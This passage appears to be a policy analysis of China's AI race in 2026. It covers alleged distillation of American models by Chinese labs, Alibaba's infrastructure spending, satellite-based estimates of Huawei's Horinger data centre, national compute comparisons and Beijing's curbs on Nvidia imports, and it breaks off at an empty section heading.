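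*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which Anthropic published on 23 February 2026, gives much more detail. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic linked the accounts to the three laboratories through internet addresses and other technical records. It said it had traced some to specific DeepSeek researchers, and that others matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's activity while MiniMax was still training a model, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release.

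Anthropic described these records but did not publish them, so outsiders must largely take the attribution on trust. None of the three laboratories had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba in a letter to senators. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* puts the alleged distillation at 28.8 million exchanges between April and June.

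Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the first 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Dividing his estimate in proportion to each company's exchanges, and assuming that Alibaba's were of similar length, gives these amounts:

| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.6 billion |
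| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 31 to 82 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 120 to 310 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 260 to 700 billion |

CNAS compares Lambert's total with the 6.4 billion tokens that R1 probably used for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model is trained to imitate good answers. It concludes that even a third of the total would be larger by "orders of magnitude", but a third would be about 8 to 21 times larger. The three companies also did not take equal shares. DeepSeek, the most famous of them, accounts for under 1% of the exchanges, and its implied share is smaller than R1's fine-tuning set, while MiniMax's is many times larger. The figures support a serious charge against MiniMax and Alibaba and a much weaker one against DeepSeek, at least when it comes to copying Claude.

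### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

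Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* ("White House Official Accuses Kimi of Copying Anthropic, Kimi Employee Hits Back") covers a more specific reply from Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee. Xia wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. Fable 5 had come out in June, but that was still only weeks before K3.

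The joke is a good answer to the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable, because nobody could have trained the whole model in that time. But it does not rule out copying at the end of training. Fine-tuning K3 on 6.4 billion tokens, the amount used for R1, would take about 4 billion trillion calculations. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved with V3, 2,048 chips could finish that in under two hours. Collecting and checking the answers to train on would take longer, but a few weeks might be enough.

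### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies concluded that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. They listed the models each company had allegedly targeted and the skills it wanted. Zhipu, for example, allegedly used billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning.

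Some details of the DeepSeek charge don't match the models' release dates. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies linked the company's campaign to the training of V3 and R1, and listed targets that included Claude 3.7 and GPT-5. But the original V3 and R1 were already public when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, so those two American models could have helped only with later versions. The older GPT-4 models on the list could have contributed to the originals.

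The agencies also wrote that the distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that they presented no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated it. A government can know about a common practice in its industry without having planned it.

Beijing replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), which rejects the charge as lacking any factual or legal basis, calls distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and says American companies have extensively distilled Chinese models. The ministry's first response on K3, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, had also combined denial with the claim that everyone distills. Neither argument deals with particular companies, a criticism that The Next Web's *China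 rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* also makes of the September reply.

The accusers have an interest in the matter. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with these labs, and Anthropic uses distillation as an argument for export controls, which it has long supported. Both companies also supported the government's investigation, so the advisory is not fully independent of their earlier claims. In July Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse normal development with unauthorised extraction. They had interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to China when it can and Hugging Face distributes Chinese models.

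Chinese researchers' own publications provide evidence independent of these companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for an investigation that AsiaOne republished as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate AI agents. These papers show that Chinese researchers trained models on the output of American ones and reported it openly. They mostly describe modest projects, so they can't confirm the volumes that Anthropic alleges.

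### How much copying can explain

In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained smaller models, of up to 13 billion parameters, on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But stricter tests showed that the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident style. They improved little on tasks that the training answers did not cover, and starting from a stronger base model helped more than adding more answers.

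Copying a model's reasoning works better. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 worked solutions, with reasoning from a Google model. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 8 of 30 problems to 15. DeepSeek ran a similar experiment with its own R1 as the teacher and 800,000 examples. A Qwen model of the same size then scored 72.6% on that competition, compared with 47% when trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher.

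The most likely reason for the difference is that Qwen had already learned a lot of mathematics in its initial training, and the worked solutions taught it to apply that knowledge step by step. If so, distillation is a fast way to bring out abilities that a strong base model nearly has, but it can't replace the trillions of tokens used to train the base model. The results also show that the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a lab benefits, since 1,000 good examples can improve a model more than a million careless ones.

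DeepSeek similarly concluded in its R1 paper that distillation is economical, but that going beyond existing limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. A different team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had warned in November 2024, according to AsiaOne, that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. That team had itself used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to further train a Qwen model.

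Chinese technical reports contain methods that no one could have learned from a chatbot's answers. In 2024, DeepSeek published one called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a checker scores them, and training favours the answers that beat the group's average. Earlier methods needed a second large model to estimate how well the first was doing, but this one doesn't. DeepSeek used it to train an experimental version of R1 without any worked examples, and the model's score on the mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

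Moonshot improved a training algorithm called Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan and others had published in 2024. Muon made training large models unstable, so Moonshot added a step that shrinks certain weights whenever the attention scores grow too large. Training of its K2 model then ran to the end without any sudden jumps in loss. Brookings notes that Moonshot also trained a reasoning model to work with four-bit numbers, which take up a quarter of the memory of the usual 16-bit ones.

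These innovations explain how Chinese laboratories train and run models cheaply, but they explain less about where the examples of expert work came from, which is where distillation would help most. CNAS observes that China has no large industry supplying such examples and training environments, and suspects that American models fill the gap. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who instead emphasise more efficient attention methods. Both explanations can be true, because they concern different parts of the work.

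CNAS also argues that copying on this scale would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it didn't pay off. But copying is cheap enough that a company like MiniMax would do it even if it expected only a modest improvement, so the scale is weak evidence of a large benefit. Even at $15 per million tokens, the price of output from Anthropic's mid-range model in early 2026, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, while MiniMax spent $180 million on research in nine months of 2025.

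Measuring how much distillation helped would require training the same large model twice, once with the copied answers and once without. Outsiders don't have the data, and most don't have the hundreds of millions of dollars that CNAS thinks this would take. An American official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The experiments fit the second view better. Distillation probably saved months on reasoning and coding, but it can't account for the base models.

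### What happened when access tightened

American companies made copying harder during 2026. In February Anthropic announced better detection, stricter checks on some types of accounts, and work on making Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. In September the security agencies recommended giving suspected copiers lower-quality answers. If Chinese progress depended heavily on distillation, that progress should have begun to slow.

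There are some signs that American safeguards against distillation have slowed Chinese labs. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed the safeguards, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's next flagship model is also stalled. But large models are often late for other reasons, and someone at a delayed lab may prefer to blame Anthropic rather than the lab's own engineers.

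Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, using a 750-billion-parameter base model it already had. The lag behind the closed frontier has not suddenly widened either. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Moonshot's K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. This is only mildly reassuring for the Chinese labs, because models released in the autumn could have used answers collected in the spring. The full effect of the restrictions would appear in 2027.

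It will be hard to isolate by then. On 19 November a new American rule began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely. Either measure could therefore explain any slowdown in 2027.

The pattern of the slowdown may help show whether it came from losing access to American models' answers or from a shortage of chips. The alleged copying focused on programming, the use of software tools and step-by-step reasoning, so if Chinese models fall further behind in those skills but not in others, the loss of answers is the more likely cause. A chip shortage should hold back almost every skill, although a lab short of chips might protect its programming work because it brings in money.

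### From copying to intent

Copying does not by itself show that a company has chosen to follow, although the agencies' phrase "development strategy" suggests that it does, and the House committee's joint report in November made a similar connection. A laboratory racing for the frontier with too few chips would copy too, since every answer that an American data centre produces saves the laboratory's own chips for other work. If, for example, such a racer would copy with a probability of 90% and a contented follower with a probability of 95%, confirming that a company copied would lower an undecided reader's estimate that it is racing only from 50% to 49%.

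The Soviet bomb is a useful comparison. The first Soviet device, tested in 1949, closely followed the American plutonium bomb, whose design Soviet spies had obtained. The Soviet Union copied it because that was the quickest and safest way to get a working weapon, not because Stalin was content to come second. In 1951 it tested a lighter, more powerful design of its own.

American practice also weakens the inference that a lab building on other models doesn't want to lead. Anthropic says that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller ones, and Meta highlighted its use of distillation when it released its open-weight Muse Glimmer in August. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) describes prominent American developers who build products on Chinese open models. These cases differ from the alleged copying because a company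 that distils its own model must first have built a stronger one, and a company that uses an open model has permission. Even so, Meta's use of distillation isn't usually taken as evidence that it doesn't want to lead.

The government's attitude is more informative than the companies' behaviour. Reuters found that official Chinese documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but do not tell companies to distil American models. That fits the adoption policy, since a factory needs a small model that does one job reliably. The USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) noted in April that the leadership had pressed laboratories to use Chinese chips, but had not put the same pressure on their training methods. A government set on overtaking America should worry about dependence on American models as well as on foreign chips, because a model trained only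 to imitate another rarely surpasses it. However, the government might also be tolerating the copying for now because it has no better alternative to offer the laboratories.

A lab that was deliberately following rather than racing would stop increasing its research budget once its models were about as good as the leader's, and spend the money on customers instead. Outsiders could observe that shift, but no Chinese lab has had the chance to make it, because none has caught up overall. DeepSeek comes closest to a test in one narrower area, making attention more efficient, where it has been among the leaders since 2024. It went on to develop sparse attention, although a company with so few chips would want further efficiency gains whatever its ambitions.

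Underinvestment in basic research would be another sign that China is a follower. Only about 7% of China's spending on research and development went to basic research in 2024, compared with roughly 15% in the United States. But this is weak evidence about AI, because the figure covers every science and has been low for decades. In the current Five-Year Plan, the government promises more basic research and work on several routes to general AI, which suggests it wants to do more than imitate. Budgets for AI research would be better evidence than either the overall spending share or the plan.

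To overtake the American models it learned from, a company would also need its own difficult problems, expert solutions and environments in which agents can practise. These are expensive, and a company content to follow could keep taking them from American models as long as it had access. If Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax respond to the restrictions by paying for such material, they are probably trying to lead. If they mainly look for new ways to obtain American answers, they are better described as following, though perhaps only because they cannot afford more.

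The most direct test of whether Chinese labs depend on copying would be a slowdown by American companies. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the capabilities China develops itself from those it derives from the United States, and ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Labs that depend on copying would soon run out of better answers to copy and would slow down too. If Chinese labs instead kept improving at the same rate and passed the American models, distillation would look in retrospect like the Soviet Union's first atomic bomb, which copied an American design before Soviet scientists built their own.

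## Spending and computing power: Alibaba's pledge and the Horinger data centre

Chinese laboratories that lose access to American models' answers will need more computing power of their own, and China's big internet companies are the most likely to pay for it. In February 2025, five weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan (then about $52 billion) for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous decade. The company did not explain how it would divide the money or which projects it would support (Fortune, 2025).

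### What Alibaba promised and what it spent

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, defines AGI, the company's ultimate goal, as AI with more than 80% of human capabilities. At Alibaba's cloud conference that September, Wu called AGI only a beginning and said the final goal was artificial superintelligence, which would improve itself and surpass people. Wu also predicted that the world would end up with only five or six very large cloud platforms. A company that wants to own one of them has to build data centres whether or not superintelligence arrives, so it isn't clear from the speech which idea is behind the spending.

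Alibaba soon raised its ambitions without naming a new sum. According to Morningstar, it planned for its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. Wu said the company would "overshoot" 380 billion yuan, but Yicai Global's *Alibaba Gains on Quarterly Profit Doubling as CEO Sees Clear AI Returns* gives the period as the next five years. If Alibaba spent less than 633 billion yuan over five years, it would be spending less per year than under its original three-year pledge. BNN Bloomberg's *Alibaba to exceed planned AI spending and says margin is secondary* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Alibaba again said it would exceed the pledge without giving a target.

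The accounts show that Alibaba has sped up its spending. Its capital spending in the six quarters to September 2026 was more than 244 billion yuan, which 凤凰网 calculates as about 64% of the pledge in half the allotted time. It spent 67.8 billion in the June quarter and 50.5 billion in the September quarter. At that pace it would reach 380 billion in the spring of 2027, almost a year early. These figures cover the whole company, so a small part of the money probably went on things other than AI and cloud computing.

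Alibaba has also made financial sacrifices to spend on AI. Its profit fell 76% in the June quarter while capital spending rose 75%, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026). In August it sold HK$80 billion of new shares to pay for AI. Its cash outflows exceeded its inflows by 34.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, and Wu does not expect cash flow to turn positive until the second half of 2028. These details are in 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* ("Cloud Profit Doubles, Ten Billion Goes into Qwen, Alibaba's Q3 Capital Spending Reaches 50.477 Billion").

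Both a company racing for the frontier and a cloud company with plenty of orders would make such sacrifices. Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers rose 64% in a year, with demand from carmakers, banks and biotechnology firms, among others, and Wu expects AI servers to pay for themselves within three years. The unit that builds the Qwen models lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, but that loss includes the cost of answering Qwen app users' questions, so the accounts don't show how much Alibaba spends on trying to reach AGI.

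### Comparing the totals

Alibaba's $52 billion, spread over three years, comes to about $17.5 billion a year. The four largest American cloud companies announced $650 billion for 2026, or 37 times as much. This comparison is unfair to China because it compares one company's old pledge with four companies' current plans. A better one includes Tencent and ByteDance.

| Company | Latest figure | Approximate yearly rate |
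|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 174 billion yuan in the year to September 2026 | $26 billion |
| Tencent | 65.1 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026 | $39 billion, if every quarter were the same |
| ByteDance | About 160 billion yuan planned for 2026 | $24 billion |
| Three Chinese companies | | $89 billion |
| Four American companies | Announced for 2026 | $650 billion |

ByteDance's figure is the least certain because the company is private and the figure comes from a December 2025 Financial Times report on its early plans. For 2025, the company had set aside more than 150 billion yuan, much of it for AI, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

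On these figures, the American companies spend about seven times as much. The gap has grown since early 2025, when ChinaTalk's Skeptic compared Alibaba's $17.5 billion with the 2024 spending of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which averaged $69 billion each. The four American companies now average more than $160 billion, while Alibaba's yearly rate has risen by about half.

Land, construction and electricity are cheaper in China, but advanced chips are not. If 70% of a data-centre budget goes on chips and other equipment at world prices, and the other 30% on things that cost half as much in China as in America, Alibaba's $26 billion would buy what $34 billion buys in America. Rising prices reduce what the money buys. Alibaba gave more expensive chip components as one reason for its 60% increase in capital spending in the September quarter, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元*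 (2026), a Chinese summary of the results. If prices had risen by 20%, that increase would have bought only a third more equipment.

The quality of the chips makes a bigger difference. Researchers usually convert chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. Huawei's Ascend 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 each equal about 2.5. Huawei also makes far fewer chips, so its total output of computing power is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Developers also lose time because the software for Chinese chips is bug-prone and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI.

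Capital spending figures also leave out rented computing power. When a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, it records the rent as a running cost, and the owner of the data centre records the capital spending. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, renting them all year would cost about $18 billion. Adding the whole sum would narrow the gap from 7:1 to about 6:1. The true adjustment is smaller, since Chinese companies built some of those sites themselves and may already count the cost as capital spending.

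### Why state programmes are not an AGI budget

The Bank of China's programme of 1 trillion yuan over five years is larger than Alibaba's pledge but harder to interpret, because it combines equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing. Loans have to be repaid, and insurance pays out only if something goes wrong. The total may also overlap with what companies report. If the bank lent Alibaba 10 billion yuan for servers, that money would count towards both the bank's trillion and Alibaba's 380 billion.

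The launch in January 2025 looked like the start of a national effort. The NDRC, MIIT and the science ministry were represented, and Zhipu's chief executive was a co-chair. The bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, called large models a strategic pillar of national security and named computing centres in China's eight designated hubs as a priority. Such centres could train a frontier model, but also run chatbots for hospitals. ChinaTalk's Skeptic adds that state banks avoid risk and are unlikely to bet heavily on AGI.

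China has also had a national chip fund, the Big Fund, since 2014. Its third round, in 2024, raised about $47 billion for chip manufacturing and related industries. AI laboratories would benefit from a better supply of domestic chips, but so would makers of cars, phones and weapons. The third round also supplied nearly all the money for a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan in January 2025, so adding the two together would count that money twice.

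Despite its name, the AI "megaproject" that the government launched after the 2017 plan spent only about $300 million on dozens of small research projects, by the Skeptic's account. An AGI budget would be money that a laboratory could spend on frontier training without repaying it or finding customers first. The trillion-yuan programme and the chip funds don't fit that description, though some of their money may well reach such a laboratory.

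### Measuring Horinger from space

Huawei has a data-centre campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the campus had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains the estimate, which is based on satellite photographs and public records.

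They began with the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much power the computers can draw. The researchers excluded the buildings in the campus's north zone, which had few cooling towers, as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the south and west zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

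Next they looked for signs that the buildings were working. One photograph showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear because the fans turn in the short time between the satellite recording one colour and the next. By August 2026 three of the four buildings seemed to be running.

The cooling indicates only how much a building could hold, so the researchers also had to estimate how full it was. Epoch AI's directory entry on the site, *Huawei Horinger*, uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for server racks in the surrounding development area. That gives about 170 megawatts for the three working buildings. The researchers then assumed that Huawei had filled the racks with chips it sold about four months earlier. They estimated that the site had 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, with the combined computing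 power of about 81,000 H100s, or about one-fourteenth that of Colossus 2.

Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips, and the researchers give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If their figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3% and 12% of its capacity. One weakness of the estimate is that the occupancy rate describes the whole area, not Huawei's buildings specifically. If every rack at Horinger were full, the estimate would rise by about a third, to 107,000, which would still leave most of the 14-fold gap with Colossus 2. If the chips were mostly 910Bs, which are less than half as fast as the 910C, the estimate would fall sharply and the gap would be wider.

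Epoch AI's cost estimate of $6.4 billion is less informative. It works out at about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction, so Epoch AI seems to have multiplied power by a standard cost. An estimate made this way can't show whether Huawei builds more cheaply than American companies do.

Huawei gives up power efficiency by using its own chips. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while a rack of 72 Nvidia B300s draws roughly 140 kilowatts, or about 0.8 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. China has enough electricity to tolerate the waste, but extra power can't make up for chips that Huawei hasn't made.

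Epoch AI expects the fourth building to bring Horinger to 104,000 H100-equivalents by late December, and a fifth to bring it to 141,000 in early 2028. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, a Huawei site in Wuhu and a VNET site in Ulanqab, though they could have missed others.

### How much computing power each country has

One data centre is weak evidence of how much computing power China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source of chips its author, Aqib Zakaria, could identify.

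| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely, mostly abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Chinese-made chips account for only about a third of the total. The range for smuggling is wide because one new case can change the estimate a lot. When American prosecutors revealed a plot to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, Zakaria's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. Remote use is uncertain because cloud companies don't publish what they rent to Chinese customers.

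Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino instead estimated how much computing power China would need to train its models and serve their users. His ChinaTalk estimate also came to 2.8 million. The two worked separately, but each estimate could easily be wrong by half, so the close match is partly luck.

A more useful check is an official speech that one of Zakaria's readers found on the website of China's National Data Administration. The speech put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. At roughly one petaflop per H100, that is about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million, excluding remote use, though the officials may have measured at a different numerical precision.

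Epoch AI counts about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, which would be 15 million. That is about eight times as much as China has within its borders, and about five times as much as Chinese companies can use anywhere. Other recent estimates are similar. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the ratio at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one.

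China is much closer to the United States in buildings and power supply than in AI computing power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. Those totals include ordinary servers as well as AI chips. Still, China has 43% as much data-centre capacity as the United States but only 12% as much AI computing power, so it is probably shorter of good chips than of places to put them.

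The shortage may soon get worse. In October the Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported a forecast that China's remote access to foreign chips would grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Three weeks later the US Commerce Department issued the new rule on overseas data centres, which requires companies to get a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to firms with headquarters in China. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American-owned customers.

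Chinese companies can probably use overseas chips for large training runs. Zakaria doubted this because of delays in sending data over long distances, but the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the same data centre, so the centre's distance from China hardly matters. Moonshot also expected its releases to slow down without overseas computing power, which suggests that it uses those chips to develop models as well as to serve customers.

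### Would Chinese companies build bigger if they could?

Low spending or computing power is evidence of China's aims only if China could have had more. In ChinaTalk's debate, the Believer blamed export controls for the lack of very large Chinese clusters. The Skeptic thought the million chips China added in 2024 were scattered among small sites because nobody believed in AGI enough to put them together.

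Counting chips makes the Skeptic's case look stronger than it is. Many of the chips sold in China that year were H20s, each with about 15% of an H100's speed. If half of the million were H20s and half were Huawei 910Bs, each equivalent to about a third of an H100, their combined computing power equalled that of about 240,000 H100s. That is enough for two clusters of 100,000 H100s, but only if every buyer had handed over its chips and stopped serving customers. Rival companies would not do that voluntarily, and as far as outsiders know, the state didn't try to make them, though it could have. The spread of chips across many companies is therefore better evidence about the government's priorities in 2024 than about the companies' ambitions.

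If the supply of chips grows, those who think constraints have held China back expect companies to build very large sites and train much larger models. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argued that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would let China build some of the largest AI data centres in the world. Those who think China has chosen not to race expect the new chips to go, like the existing ones, into many small sites and everyday services, with no increase in the size of the largest training runs.

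Chip supply grew in 2026, mainly because Huawei made more, and companies built larger sites. Horinger now has more than 100,000 chips, though they are spread across three buildings and probably serve many customers. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* sets out to test. In August Zhipu began operating part of a one-gigawatt site for training its models on Chinese chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre*.

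The gigawatt is more a goal than a present capacity. At Horinger's rate of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, Zhipu would need about 665,000 Huawei chips to fill the site. Huawei had sold only 907,000 of its 910Cs to all its customers by the end of March 2026. A company would not plan a site like that for everyday services alone, so the plan is good evidence that Zhipu wants to train much larger models than it can today.

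Chinese chips may also be less scattered than the Skeptic's description suggests. Horinger has about 4% of the AI computing power inside China, while Colossus 2 has about 8% of America's. The national totals date from earlier in the year, so both shares are probably a little lower now. American computing power is only about twice as concentrated by this measure, so most of the 14-fold difference between the two sites comes from America having more chips.

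Alibaba's results in November provide separate evidence about what limits its spending. On 19 November, the day the American rule took effect, Wu told investors that changes in countries' computing policies might force Alibaba to lower its long-term targets for computing power and its total investment. One of those targets was 20 gigawatts of data centres, nearly as much as all of China has now. Wu also cut the forecast for next year's growth in cloud revenue from 50% to between 30% and 45%. If a lack of interest had been holding Alibaba back, losing access to chips would hardly put its plans in doubt. Executives like to blame governments for bad news, but even with this explanation, Alibaba's American shares gave up an early gain of 3% and closed lower.

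The evidence of 2026 therefore supports the Believer's view of companies. Alibaba spent faster than it had promised, and companies built larger sites as chips became available. When Washington threatened the chip supply, Alibaba warned that it might scale back its plans. The purpose of the extra chips is less clear. Alibaba would want more of them to serve its cloud customers even if it had no interest in AGI, and Tencent and ByteDance also have hundreds of millions of users to serve. Zhipu's site, however, is for training.

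The Skeptic is still right about the government, which has left the chips divided among competing companies and has limited imports of Nvidia chips. Some local data centres are also idle, which would be strange if China were putting every available chip into a race.

How Alibaba uses its own chips may soon show more clearly what the company wants. Its chip unit, T-Head, plans to begin mass production of the Zhenwu V900 in early 2027, and says the chip has three times the computing power of its current model. Alibaba has already begun training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips. It will have to divide the new supply between its own laboratory and its cloud customers. If T-Head's output rose but cloud revenue from outside customers grew more slowly than Wu forecast, and a much larger Qwen model followed, Alibaba would be giving up sales to reach the frontier.

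## Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia chips

Beijing, like Washington, has kept American chips from Chinese companies, even though China's biggest technology companies wanted more Nvidia chips. In early November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report that relies on unnamed sources. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory. By ChinaTalk's count of the chips already in China, the stockpile would have raised the country's domestic computing power by about a third.

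### How the H20 went unsold

The US government barred sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later it also barred the slowed-down versions. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales by requiring a licence, but it reversed that decision in July. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the chip had "played a significant role" in the rise of companies like DeepSeek, Wccftech reported. In August President Trump let the sales go ahead in return for 15% of the revenue.

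By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips. On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden functions that could let someone track a chip or switch it off remotely. Nvidia said the H20 had none. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders had also taken offence at a remark by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025 and about $50 million in the quarter to October.

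Beijing has not published a general ban. Apart from the CAC's summons, outsiders know of the instructions below mainly from anonymous sources in Reuters, the Financial Times and The Information.

| Date | Body | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | CAC | Nvidia must explain alleged backdoors in the H20 |
| August 2025 | CAC, NDRC and MIIT | Companies should avoid the H20 |
| September 2025 | CAC | Large companies must stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China |
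| October 2025 | Customs | Officers at major ports must check chip shipments |
| November 2025 | Not identified | New state-funded data centres must use Chinese AI chips |
| Mid-January 2026 | Customs | H200s may not enter |
| Late January 2026 | Not identified | Three internet companies may import several hundred thousand H200s |
| July 2026 | Not identified | Companies may apply for limited numbers of H200s, for training |
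| August 2026 | NDRC and other regulators | The NDRC must approve each purchase, and most of the chips must stay outside the mainland |

China lost fairly little by turning down the H20, since Huawei's 910C is about five times as fast. Speed alone overstates Huawei's advantage, because the H20 has fast memory and runs Nvidia's well-tested software. Still, even a government racing for the frontier might have refused the H20 in the hope of a better offer.

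### Two governments and the H200

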